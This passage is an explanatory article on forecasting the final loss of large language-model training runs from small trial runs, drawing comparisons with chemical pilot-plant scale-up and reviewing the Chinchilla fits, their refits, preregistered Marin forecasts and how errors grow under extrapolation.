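# Forecasting large AI training runs from small ones, compared with the scale-up of chemical processes

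## What is forecast, and why small trials are used

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, train small models first and use the results to predict how a much larger and more expensive one will turn out. Chemical engineers have a similar, older practice. Before building a commercial plant, they often build a pilot plant, a small working version of the process, to get the figures they need for the design. In both fields, the full-size version costs too much to build as an experiment, and the small version differs from it in ways that may or may not matter.

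### What happens in a training run

A language model is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A model's size usually means its number of parameters, N. The training text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the amount of data is the number of tokens, D.

Greene (2026) describes the basic pretraining procedure in *Compression and Intelligence*. The developer first gives the model's parameters random values, then runs the model on a passage of text. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A formula scores how well those probabilities matched the real text, and an algorithm shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the real text more probable. The developer repeats the prediction, scoring and adjustment over billions or trillions of tokens.

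The score is the loss, which is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) illustrates this with the sentence "I really like chocolate". With invented numbers, suppose a model gives "really" a probability of 0.2, "like" 0.5 and "chocolate" 0.05. The negative logarithms are 1.61, 0.69 and 3.00, so the loss is 1.77. Raising e to that power gives the perplexity, which carries the same information. Here it is about 5.8, roughly the uncertainty of choosing among six equally likely tokens. Lower is better for both measures. If more training raises the probability of "chocolate" to 0.10, the loss falls to 1.54 and the perplexity to 4.6.

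Real differences between models look small on this scale. In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of its own models in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by its chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026). According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the essay puts the loss at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a later model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. These losses correspond to a rise in the typical probability given to the correct next token, from 37% to 40% to 47%.

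Those losses are measured on one fixed set of OpenAI's own program code that was kept out of training, so comparing them with another company's losses is of little use. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that scores differ with the training data and with the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Raschka suggests loss per byte of text as a fairer basis for comparison when tokenizers differ. The problem is milder in forecasting, because a developer can use the same tokenizer and test text for the small models and the large one.

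Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations in the run. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) uses the standard approximation C = 6ND. Each token takes about two operations per parameter to produce the prediction and about four more to work out the adjustments. A model with a billion parameters and 20 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10^20 operations. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations each, and many took far fewer. A run of 10^26 operations would be about 800,000 times the size of the billion-parameter run.

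After pretraining comes post-training, which shapes behaviour and skills. Developers fine-tune the model on chosen examples and use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training procedure rewards good attempts. Anthropic's chief science officer notes that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). A forecast of loss therefore covers only part of the finished product, and the size of that part has changed over time. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that GPT-4 did equally well on average on multiple-choice exams before and after post-training. But OpenAI's curve shows little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and thezvi concludes that the company's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training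 and the shift to reasoning models.

### Why the large run usually happens once

Developers use small trials mainly because large training runs are expensive. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) estimates that, among models that ranked in the top ten by compute at their release, training costs have grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2016, with a 90% interval from 2.0 to 2.9. At that rate, costs rise roughly a thousandfold in eight years. The paper also cites a statement by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that leading developers would probably spend close to a billion dollars on a single run in 2024.

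Training a full-size model costs too much for developers to try five versions and keep the best. Yet each run involves many choices, together called its recipe: the mix of data, the architecture (the layout of the calculation), the optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters), and the hyperparameters (settings, such as the learning rate, that the developer fixes beforehand). A team can try dozens of learning rates on a small model in a week. OpenAI wrote that extensive model-specific tuning was not feasible for a run the size of GPT-4, so it worked on methods that behave predictably across sizes, so that choices made on small models would also work on large ones.

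The builders want to know three things in advance.

One quantity developers forecast is the final loss. They fit a formula, called a scaling law, to the losses of finished small runs and use it to predict the loss at the larger size. This lets them compare recipes without fully training every candidate. Researchers at MIT and IBM fitted more than a thousand scaling laws to 485 existing models, according to MIT EECS's *How to build AI scaling laws for efficient LLM training*. They concluded that an error of about 4% is the best to expect, because random differences between otherwise identical runs produce that much noise, but that forecasts with errors of up to 20% are still useful for decisions. By OpenAI's figures, loss fell by about 8% from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and by about 16% from GPT-4 to the model with the groundbreaking mathematics. A 20% error is larger than either fall, though the comparison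 is loose because the MIT and IBM team worked with other models and other test text. A forecast with that error may be good enough to reject a bad recipe but no help in judging what the finished model will be able to do.

Builders also want to forecast how well a model will do on downstream tasks, such as answering questions, writing working code or finding a flaw in a program. Customers and safety teams care about these tasks, whereas loss is an average over all kinds of text. Before GPT-4's training ended, OpenAI forecast the share of problems it would solve on part of a programming test called HumanEval. The forecast was very accurate for the group of problems shown in detail in the GPT-4 Technical Report, which also says that certain capabilities "remain hard to predict".

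The last thing to forecast is whether the run will finish without trouble. A large run occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months, during which hardware fails and the loss can jump upward, sometimes without coming back down. A loss forecast helps a little. OpenAI made its loss prediction for GPT-4 shortly after the run started, without using any partial results, and then compared it with the outcome "to increase confidence in our training". A final loss well above the forecast would have suggested a fault somewhere in the run, but OpenAI would still have had to find the fault, and most of the money would already have been spent.

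OpenAI also gave a safety reason in the same report. Having some idea of a model's capabilities before training "can improve decisions around alignment, safety, and deployment", where alignment means getting a model to behave as its developers intend. If a developer learns in advance that a model is likely to be good at breaking into computer systems, it can prepare safeguards or decide not to train the model. OpenAI said it planned to register predictions for various capabilities before large training runs begin, and hoped this would become "a common goal in the field".

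Pachocki has since proposed using loss as a shared measure for safety standards. As Kaplan describes the proposal, companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. A company could watch the loss during a run and stop at the limit, but with a forecast it could avoid paying for a run it would have to abandon. Kaplan agrees that loss is useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it.

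### From laboratory bench to commercial plant

Chemical engineers also go from small to large in stages. A chemist first runs the reaction in laboratory glassware to establish that it works and what it yields. Engineers then build a pilot plant, in many projects a demonstration plant large enough to show that the process runs reliably over long periods, and finally the commercial plant. Cleaver's *Rules of Thumb* gives typical sizes for a stirred tank, perhaps the most common piece of process equipment: about a litre in the laboratory, 500 to 1,000 litres in the pilot plant, and 10,000 litres in production.

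The argument for paying for the middle stages is old. In *Scaleup Issues from Bench to Pilot*, Gertenbach and Cooper (2009) quote Leo Baekeland, who invented Bakelite, the first fully man-made plastic: "Commit your blunders on a small scale; make your profits on a large ..." They add that pilot plants are expensive, but changing a process in a full-scale plant costs much more.

A pilot plant is supposed to provide much more information than the reaction's yield. Gertenbach and Cooper, who worked at a company that designs and runs such plants, list the product's purity under continuous operation, reagent consumption, capital and operating costs, environmental data for permits, the suitability of the construction materials, and the build-up of deposits inside the equipment. Many of these issues never arise in the laboratory, where an expert runs the process for a few hours in clean glassware.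 Gertenbach and Cooper give the example of fermentation. Researchers often select a microorganism on pure laboratory sugar, but the commercial plant will feed it sugars extracted from wood, which contain impurities. The organism may then grow poorly, mutate or lose out to competing organisms, and the researchers have to go back to basic work.

Their rule is therefore that engineers should design a pilot plant by scaling down the commercial operation, never by scaling up the laboratory apparatus. Cleaver likewise says that a flask in a water bath is the wrong equipment to scale up from if the target is a reactor with material flowing through it continuously.

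Neither source gives a fixed rule for how big the pilot plant should be. A smaller one is cheaper to run and makes less waste, but a larger one needs less scaling up to reach full size. Some steps need no trial. Distilling ethanol from water is standard technology, so Gertenbach and Cooper would normally leave it out of the pilot plant. But they would include it if the ethanol or water flows back into the process, because impurities could build up.

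### How far beyond the trials

A forecast can fall inside or outside the range of the trials it is based on. Suppose a developer has trained models with 10^20, 10^21 and 10^22 operations. Estimating the loss of a run with 3 × 10^21 operations is interpolation. There are measurements on both sides, and any reasonable curve through them will give nearly the same answer. Estimating the loss at 10^25 operations is extrapolation, because all the measurements are from smaller runs. Curves that agree closely over the trials can diverge beyond them. The scale factor, which measures how far a forecast extrapolates, is the size of the target divided by the size of the largest trial used to predict it, or 1,000 in this case.

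Scale factors in the two fields differ a good deal. The final step for Cleaver's tanks, from pilot to production, increases volume by a factor of 10 to 20. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's programming results from models with at most a thousandth of its compute. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* extrapolates loss over a factor of about 300 in compute and average test error over a factor of about 20. This comparison is an inference that none of the sources makes, and a factor of 20 in litres is not obviously easier or harder than a factor of 20 in operations. AI developers have one advantage over the fermentation researchers, which is that a small model can train on a sample of the same text as the large one instead of a purer substitute.

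A forecast from small runs also assumes a fixed recipe, whereas the trend in a company's models over the years reflects both larger runs and better recipes. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) plotted OpenAI's losses against release dates and found that they fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since. Raschka wished for the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would come closer to showing what scale alone had contributed.

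A chemical process can behave differently at a larger size, even when the recipe stays the same. In the standard example, which Cleaver gives, a tank made ten times bigger in every direction holds 1,000 times as much liquid but has only 100 times as much surface to cool it. Each litre therefore has a tenth of the cooling surface it had in the small tank, while a reaction that gives off heat still produces as much heat per litre. The temperature can then rise out of control, and Cleaver writes that this has led to serious accidents "all too frequently". Engineers therefore choose which ratios to hold constant between the sizes, a condition they call similarity.

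The tank suggests one condition for a small trial's result to hold at full size, which is that the same mechanism controls the process at both sizes. At one litre, heat escapes easily and the chemistry determines how the batch behaves, but at 10,000 litres the cooling may determine it. Engineers use the word "regime" for a range of conditions in which one mechanism stays in control. Even a curve that fits well within one regime doesn't show where the next one begins.

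## Predicting the final loss of a training run

As long as the large run stays in the same regime as the small ones, predicting its loss is a matter of fitting a curve and extending it. The best-known curve comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, a 2022 paper by Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. People usually call it the Chinchilla paper, after the model it introduced. The formula is

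L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the final loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, the floor that the loss approaches as the model and its data grow without limit. It is above zero because nobody can predict real text perfectly. A/N^α is the extra loss that comes from a model of limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss that comes from limited data. A developer gets the five constants E, A, α, B and β by fitting the formula to finished runs, and they hold only for the recipe behind those runs.

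### From small runs to a formula

The developer starts by choosing a recipe, which has to include rules for the settings that should change with size. A learning rate that suits a small model is often too high for a large one, and a badly tuned large run will have a higher final loss than a curve fitted to well-tuned small runs predicts. Marin, a project that trains language models in public, has a formula for the learning rate. Dial (2026), in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*, gives the version for its latest model. Doubling either the number of training tokens or the model's width lowers the learning rate by about a fifth if nothing else changes.

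The developer next trains a ladder of small models, picking several compute budgets and training models of different sizes within each. The larger models get fewer tokens so that 6ND stays the same. At a given budget, the smallest models can't make full use of their text and the largest are trained on too little of it, so the loss is lowest at a size in between. Uslu, Nachman and Ré (2026), in *Predict before you train*, built such a ladder for models that classify jets, the sprays of particles from accelerator collisions. They used ten budgets and 136 combinations of budget and model size. For each combination, they varied the learning rate and the random starting point and kept only the run with the lowest loss.

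The fit takes little compute. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (Li and Maddison, 2026) describes the Chinchilla procedure, in which a program searches for the five constants that bring the logarithm of the predicted loss closest, on average, to the logarithm of the measured loss. A penalty keeps a few odd runs from dominating the result.

The fitted formula also gives the best way to divide compute between model size and data. With C = 6ND fixed, a model that is 1% larger has to make do with about 1% fewer tokens. The larger size lowers A/N^α by about α percent, and the missing data raises B/D^β by about β percent. At the best split the two effects cancel:

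αA/N^α = βB/D^β

Solving this together with C = 6ND gives a model size that grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and a quantity of data that grows as C^(α/(α+β)). With those sizes, both extra terms shrink at the same rate as compute grows, so the loss along the best split depends on compute alone:

L = E + K/C^γ, where γ = αβ/(α+β)

and K collects the other constants. To extrapolate, the developer puts the planned N and D, or just the planned C, into the formula and reads off L.

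The 2022 fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. The Chinchilla model had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 5.9 × 10^23 operations. Seventy billion to the power 0.34 is about 4,870, so the model-size term is 406.4/4,870, or 0.083. The data term is 410.7/2,520, or 0.163. Adding the floor, E, gives a predicted loss of 1.94, of which 87% is the floor.

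Since β/(α+β) is 0.45, a run with ten times the compute should use a model 2.8 times as large and 3.5 times as much data. The combined exponent γ is 0.154, so this increase in compute removes about 30% of the loss above the floor. Zhao and Ren (2026) state in *Foundations of the Scaling Law* that halving that part of the loss takes 2^(1/γ) times the compute, or about 90 times here.

There is something odd in these constants. Put Chinchilla's own budget into the formula for the best split and it recommends about 32 billion parameters and 3 trillion tokens, a model less than half the size of the one DeepMind trained. DeepMind had also estimated the split in two other ways, and both pointed to a larger model. But the predicted loss for the smaller model is 1.93, hardly different from 1.94. The loss changes very little near the best split, so a formula can forecast loss well and still be a poor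 guide to model size. (Later refits of the same data moved the constants, which is another reason to treat this as a historical example.)

### What half a percent is worth

A 0.5% error in the loss corresponds to a much larger error in compute. On a loss of 1.94, it is about 0.01. A larger model or more data could remove only the 0.25 of that loss that lies above the floor, and the error is about 4% of this amount. With γ at 0.154, removing 4% takes about 1.3 times the compute. If the large run ends 0.5% above its forecast, the developer has a model that, according to the forecast, should have cost about three quarters as much.

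The same arithmetic converts other errors in predicted loss into differences in compute. At this point on the Chinchilla curve, lowering the loss by 0.2% takes 1.1 times the compute, lowering it by 1% takes 1.7 times, and lowering it by 4% takes about 12 times. Even a 4% error, which the MIT and IBM researchers thought was the best to expect, therefore corresponds to a large difference in compute.

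Newer measurements give similar estimates of how much compute a half-percent difference in loss corresponds to. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) lists the losses, in bits per byte of text, of one company's training runs at successive powers of ten in compute. Going from 10^23 to 10^24 operations lowered the loss by 4% on private program code, 6% on research papers and 9% on mathematical reasoning. At those rates, a half-percent difference in loss corresponds to about 1.3, 1.2 and 1.1 times the compute, respectively.

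Forecast error matters most when a developer is choosing between training recipes. If the final losses of two recipes differ by half a percent at full size, a forecast with a half-percent error can't reliably rank them.

*A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2024), by a team from MIT and IBM, reports that a different random starting point changes the loss by at most 4%. Several teams have regularly forecast the loss to within half a percent, which would be impossible if changes as large as 4% were typical. A single team with one carefully tuned recipe probably faces much less noise.

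### How far the forecasts have reached

OpenAI's loss forecast for GPT-4 is the most famous and among the hardest to check. OpenAI fitted the one-variable curve, with a floor, to the losses of smaller models on its internal program code. The GPT-4 Technical Report describes these models as using "at most 10,000x less compute", which could refer to the smallest trial or the largest. No trial used more than a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, so the scale factor was between 1,000 and 10,000, a long extrapolation on either reading. The report gives no figure for the error, only a chart on which GPT-4's loss sits on the extended curve. The chart covers so many powers of ten that an error of 1% would be hard to see. OpenAI published the forecast only in March 2023, together with the result, well after training had ended.

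Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, argue that the Chinchilla formula is too rigid because it assumes that extra data helps models of every size at the same rate. Their formula, Farseer, lets the data term's coefficient and exponent change with model size. With the published constants, the data exponent falls from about 0.31 for a model with a billion parameters to about 0.14 for one with 25 billion. The group trained about 1,000 models, using roughly 3 million hours on high-end chips, and tested the formula on combinations of model size and data outside the range used to fit it. Farseer's average error was 0.50%, compared with 2.68% for the Chinchilla formula. Its error on the largest model, which had 25.1 billion parameters, was 0.47%.

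However, these tests did not extrapolate very far. Li and colleagues describe the 25-billion-parameter model as more than ten times beyond the largest scale in the fit, but *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026), which reuses their data, puts the seven large held-back runs only 1.7 to 5.4 times beyond the fitted runs in compute. Predictions were also less accurate further from the fitted models. When Li and colleagues fitted Farseer to models of up to 1.9 billion parameters, its prediction of the loss of 6.4-billion-parameter models was off by 0.6%. With models of up to 5.4 billion parameters in the fit, the error fell to 0.06%.

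Li and Maddison extrapolated over a much larger scale factor, but with smaller models. They built a simplified mathematical description of training, the noisy quadratic system, instead of choosing a curve that looks right. In this system, training is a descent down a bowl-shaped surface with infinitely many directions, some steep and some nearly flat. A model with N parameters can move only along the N steepest. The predicted loss has four parts: the floor, the error in the directions the model lacks, the error left because training stops after a limited number of steps, and the error from noise, since each step uses only a small batch of text. The Chinchilla formula approximates the first three but omits the fourth, so it can't predict the effect of changing the batch size.

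The noisy quadratic system and the Chinchilla formula were both fitted to runs of up to 6 × 10^16 operations and tested on runs up to about 1,000 times larger. On an error scale where lower is better, but which doesn't translate directly into percent, the noisy quadratic system scored 2.5 on the large runs and the Chinchilla formula 9.0. On the small runs used for fitting, the noisy quadratic system scored 2.8 and the Chinchilla formula 0.8. The formula that fitted the known data better gave the worse forecast, which is a good reason to distrust any scaling law when only its fit is reported. The Chinchilla formula kept up with the noisy quadratic system for extrapolations of up to about 20-fold, then deteriorated quickly by 100-fold.

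The experiments were all small. The largest test run used 6 × 10^19 operations, and the models had at most 2 billion parameters and read passages of 128 tokens from a vocabulary of 3,000. The test was also retrospective, since Li and Maddison held back runs they had trained themselves.

Uslu and colleagues, by contrast, trained their test models after making the fit. They fitted the plain Chinchilla formula to runs of up to 3 × 10^18 operations and tested it on five larger models, the largest trained with 113 times that much compute. The predicted losses were off by 0.26% on average and 0.66% at worst. They present this as the first validated forecast of a scaling law in particle physics. They report the forecasts and outcomes together and don't mention publishing the forecasts earlier.

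These small percentage errors make the forecasts look somewhat more accurate than they were, because loss falls very slowly in this setting. Between the two largest models, compute tripled and the loss fell by only 0.7%. At that rate, the 0.22% error on the largest model corresponds to a factor of about 1.4 in compute. All five models also made about 2.8 passes over the same collection of jets, so they are not five independent tests of how loss depends on data. But the small runs had made less than one pass, so the formula stayed accurate despite a change that could have made it fail.

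The Chinchilla formula worked over a factor of 113 here but failed well before that for Li and Maddison, and tuning may be part of the reason. Uslu and colleagues searched for a good learning rate at each combination of size and budget, whereas Li and Maddison's main experiment started every run at the same rate. If the best rate changes with size, a shared rate will be further from the best one for larger models, and the formula has no term for that. This explanation is an inference from the two set-ups, and neither paper tests it. Tuning can't be the full explanation unless DeepMind's runs had a similar fault, because Li and Maddison found that the formula's predictions also got worse on DeepMind's data with a 50-fold gap.

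The floor, E, seems to matter less for these forecasts than one might expect. Uslu and colleagues could set it anywhere from 0 to 0.2 with almost no change in the quality of the fit. Farseer's fitted formula has practically no floor. It predicts a loss near zero for a model of unlimited size, which can't be right for real text. Both still forecast well. A fitted E is better understood as a constant that helps give the curve the right shape than as a measurement of how predictable language is.

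A different approach is to learn the prediction from past runs instead of using a fixed formula. In *Configuration-to-Performance Scaling Law with Neural Ansatz*, Zhang, Wen and Ma (2026) trained an existing language model with 1.7 billion parameters on the logs of more than 3,000 finished runs, all of models with fewer than 430 million parameters. It takes the settings of a run as input, including the optimizer, learning rate and batch size, and outputs a correction to the Chinchilla prediction. They report that on larger models, with up to ten times the compute of any run in the training data, it predicted the final loss with 20 to 40% less error than the Chinchilla formula, depending on the source of the logs.

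The comparison is a bit unfair to the Chinchilla formula, which gives the same answer whatever the learning rate, because many of these runs were deliberately mistuned. But the method is meant to account for such settings. A developer whose hardware forces an awkward batch size needs a forecast for that batch size, and a formula in N and D alone can't provide one. Zhang and colleagues don't expect the predictor to work on a new architecture or dataset without further training. They, too, tested it on runs that had already finished.

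### Forecasts published before the run ended

When a team publishes a forecast together with its outcome, readers can't tell whether the team tried several formulas on the held-back runs and reported the best, or whether other forecasts missed and were never published. Marin addresses both problems by preregistering its forecasts. It publishes the predicted loss of each big run in advance and then streams the run live.

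Marin's best result so far is Delphi, a family of models with training budgets from 3 × 10^18 to 10^23 operations. According to Marin's *About Delphi*, the team used the smaller models to predict the final loss of the largest, which had 25 billion parameters and was trained on about 600 billion tokens. The preregistered forecast used 300 times less compute than the run and came within 0.2% of the actual loss. On the Chinchilla curve, a 0.2% difference in loss would correspond to a difference in compute of about 1.1 times.

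Marin then switched to a mixture-of-experts architecture, which uses only some of the model's parameters for each token. The first large model of this kind had 129 billion parameters, with 16 billion active per token. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) forecast a loss of 2.252. The actual loss was lower, by less than 1% according to *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026). Dial reports that a second such model, with 67 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens, also landed within 1% of its forecast. These two runs used about as much compute as the largest Delphi model. A 1% margin is looser than Delphi's, since a 1% difference in loss can correspond to a 1.7-fold difference in compute, but these forecasts were for a much newer training recipe.

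The most ambitious forecast is for a model with 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active, trained on 18 trillion tokens. Its training took roughly 2.5 × 10^24 operations, about 25 times as many as Delphi's largest run. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced a public prediction of the model's score on Paloma, a standard benchmark, based on runs 300 times smaller. In early September, a couple of weeks into training, Hall wrote that the run was "lining up with our predictions". The run finished on 5 November.

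This forecast is a weaker test than Delphi's because the team expected to improve the model during the run. Open Athena therefore called the prediction a lower bound on performance. Dial says the team changed the data mixture twice during training and lengthened the passages the model reads. Those changes could explain a result better than the forecast, so outsiders could learn much about the formula only from a worse one.

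The wish for a reliable forecast also affected the design. Dial writes that the two earlier mixture-of-experts runs were evidence of stability, and that this evidence would not have applied to a very different architecture. A new idea therefore had to offer a larger advantage to be included. Anyone who relies on small trials probably faces some version of this tradeoff, because the trials are most informative about designs close to those already tried.

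| Forecast | Largest scale factor in compute | Error | Public before the run ended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4 (2023) | 1,000 to 10,000 | no figure published | no |
| Li and colleagues, Farseer (2025) | about 5 | 0.50% on average | none reported |
| Li and Maddison (2026) | about 1,000 | 2.5, against 9.0 for the Chinchilla formula (not percent) | no, retrospective |
| Zhang and colleagues (2026) | 10 | 20 to 40% lower than the Chinchilla formula's | no, retrospective |
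| Uslu and colleagues (2026) | 113 | 0.26% on average, 0.66% at worst | none reported |
| Marin, Delphi (2026) | 300 | within 0.2% | yes |
| Marin, 129 billion parameters (2026) | not stated | within 1% | yes |
| Marin, 535 billion parameters (2026) | 300 | on forecast in early September | yes |

The errors don't grow steadily with the scale factor. Delphi's error over a factor of 300 was smaller than Farseer's over a factor of about 5. The two losses are on different material, so the comparison only weakly suggests that a consistent recipe matters at least as much as the scale factor.

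### Language models as forecasters

A researcher watching a run often judges it from its settings and the first part of the loss curve, without fitting a formula to a ladder of smaller runs. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (November 2026), Zhao, Li and colleagues tested whether language models can do the same. They gave 11 language models the first 20% of the loss curve from each of 682 real training runs, along with the settings, a description and parts of the code, and asked them to predict the rest of the curve. This is easier than forecasting before launch, and the first 20% of a frontier run would already be very expensive.

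The scoring gives 0 for repeating the last value seen and 1 for a perfect forecast. On loss curves from pretraining and fine-tuning, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.66 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 0.65. A score of 0.66 means an error about a third as large as that of repeating the last value. The best curve-fitting program, which used only the numbers, was close behind at 0.62. On these smooth curves, the description and code didn't consistently help the language models.

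The language models had a clearer advantage on reinforcement learning runs. The reward, which measures how well the attempts of the model being trained are going, fluctuates much more than the loss. The best language model scored 0.43, against 0.13 for the best curve fitter in the main comparison, and about a third of that lead came from reading the description and the code.

Zhao and colleagues found that adding related runs to the prompt helped most in predicting loss curves, reducing the error by 39%. This is similar to a scaling ladder, with a language model in place of the formula. They also trained a small open model, with 9 billion parameters, on public logs, and it matched the best language model on loss curves.

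The forecasts can already save some compute. In one experiment, the runs differed by a code change that took effect only after the visible first 20% of training, so it was impossible to tell them apart from their early curves. Given a description of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 ordered all 36 pairs correctly, whereas picking the run that was ahead at the 20% mark was right in 46% of cases.

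Forecasts of failure have been much less reliable. Zhao and colleagues' study included runs that eventually failed, and no language model, curve fitter or other method could reliably tell these apart from healthy runs in advance.

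## How small errors grow when the curve is extended

A formula can match every small run closely and still give a bad forecast for a large one. For example, *A Hitchhiker’s Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* predicted the loss of Meta's largest OPT model, which has 175 billion parameters, from smaller OPT models. The error was 15% when predicting from the 30-billion-parameter model, 25% from 13 billion, and 37% from 8.7 billion. The paper took its constants for model size from another family of models, which may account for part of the error, but the error clearly grew with the gap in size.

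R², the usual measure of fit, is a poor guide to how much errors will grow when a curve is extended. It is the share of the variation in the measured losses that a formula accounts for, so 1 is a perfect fit. *Skaling* (Videau and colleagues, 2026) lists fits of the Chinchilla formula to several sets of runs. On two of these sets R² was above 0.99, yet errors far outside the fitted range were larger than errors inside it, by a factor of about three on one set and about six on the other.

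### The fit as a straight line

Suppose for a moment that the irreducible loss, or floor, is known. Subtract it from each measured loss, take logarithms of the remainder and of the compute, and the scaling law becomes a straight line. Fitting the law is then ordinary linear regression. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, use this simplification to work out how an error in one trial affects the forecast. On the logarithmic scale the forecast is a weighted sum of the measurements. With K trials at log-sizes u₁ to u_K, the weight of trial j in a forecast at log-size u* is

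h_j = 1/K + (u* − ū)(u_j − ū)/S

where ū is the average log-size of the trials and S is the sum of their squared distances from that average.

When a line is fitted to four trials at 10^18, 10^19, 10^20 and 10^21 operations, their weights in a forecast for 10^22 are −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. In a forecast for 10^25, they are −1.4, −0.3, 0.8 and 1.9. If the largest trial's loss above the floor is 1% too high, the forecast for 10^25 will be about 1.9% too high. The smallest trial has a negative weight because an overly high loss there makes the line too steep and the forecast too low. Badly trained small models can therefore make the forecast for the large one too optimistic.

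If all four trials have independent errors of about 1%, the typical error of the forecast is 1.2% at 10^22 and 2.5% at 10^25. The error grows fairly slowly, and it applies only to the part of the loss above the floor. For Chinchilla that part was about 13% of the total, so an error of 2.5% in it would change the predicted loss by only 0.3%. This probably helps explain how some teams have forecast loss so accurately over a factor of 100 or more.

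In practice nobody knows the floor, and Zhao and Ren point out that estimating it adds an uncertainty tied to the uncertainty in the slope. Over a limited range, a high floor that the loss approaches quickly looks much like a low floor that it approaches slowly. Researchers can distinguish the two only once the curve begins to flatten, and small runs are usually far from that point.

### Different constants for the same runs

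The Chinchilla formula shows how much this matters. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 245 of DeepMind's runs from a published chart, reading each loss from the colour of its dot, and fitted the formula again. They left out five runs that had very little data for their model size and unusually high losses. Their result was

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

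DeepMind published rounded constants, but the paper's source file contains more precise values. The table gives the loss that each set predicts for three models, all with 20 tokens per parameter.

| Constants | Floor | 1 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters (Chinchilla) | 10 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, as printed | 1.69 | 2.58 | 1.94 | 1.75 |
| DeepMind, unrounded | 1.69 | 2.53 | 1.92 | 1.74 |
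| Besiroglu and colleagues, 240 runs | 1.82 | 2.53 | 1.97 | 1.84 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, all 245 runs | 1.89 | 2.53 | 2.01 | 1.91 |

The forecasts in the last three rows agree at a billion parameters. The gap between the highest and lowest is about 5% at Chinchilla's size and more than 9% at 10 trillion parameters, with roughly 20,000 times Chinchilla's compute. Restoring five of the 245 runs to the fit raised the forecast at 10 trillion parameters from 1.84 to 1.91. The differences are much larger when measured in compute. According to DeepMind's unrounded constants, a model with about 270 billion parameters would reach a loss of 1.84 with less than a thousandth of the compute that the 240-run fit requires.

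At Chinchilla's size, the printed constants look closer to the refit than the unrounded ones do, but only because two errors partly cancel. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that rounding the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 makes the data term about 13% too large for a typical run.

The other mistake was in DeepMind's fitting program, which averaged the errors over all runs instead of adding them up. The results were so small that the program stopped before it reached the best fit, as one of the lead authors later confirmed. This also explains why DeepMind's formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter and recommended a much smaller model than Chinchilla. The refit gives about 20, the ratio DeepMind used for Chinchilla.

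Stopping early also made the constants look far too precise. DeepMind gave a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent that sets how fast the best model size grows with compute. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that such a narrow range would have required about 600,000 runs, but DeepMind probably had fewer than 500. Their own 80% range is about 0.05 wide, and *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026), which recovered the data separately, found a width of 0.045. For a run of 10^26 operations, the refit is compatible with 4 to 40 tokens per parameter, which puts the best model size between about 650 billion and 2 trillion parameters.

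Even with a better program for fitting the curve, constants that match the trial runs about equally well can give very different forecasts. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, fitted the Chinchilla formula in the standard way to four published sets of trial runs. They then looked for other constants that matched each set at least as well but gave the most different forecasts at 300 times the largest trial. Depending on the set, the forecasts of the compute needed to reach a target loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146. Some of that range comes from poor optimization, since the standard fits had errors 2% to 180% above the lowest possible. But in an artificial example, the forecasts from two fits within 1% of the best possible still differed by a factor of about 75.

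One of the four sets came from Marin's Delphi models, and Marin's own forecast over a factor of 300 was within 0.2% of the actual loss. These results conflict less than they seem to, because a 14-fold difference in compute corresponds to only about 4% of the loss at Chinchilla's point on the curve. Mlodozeniec and Frei were also looking for the extremes, and the fit a team actually uses may lie well inside them. Still, a team that publishes only one curve doesn't show readers how wide the range is. Mlodozeniec and Frei's method finds the range with a mathematical guarantee, by dividing the possible constants into boxes and discarding each box that can't contain a good enough fit. It takes under a minute for each end of the range when there are three constants, but the Chinchilla formula has five, and that required too much computation for them to run the method at the precision they needed.

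### Opposite advice on model size

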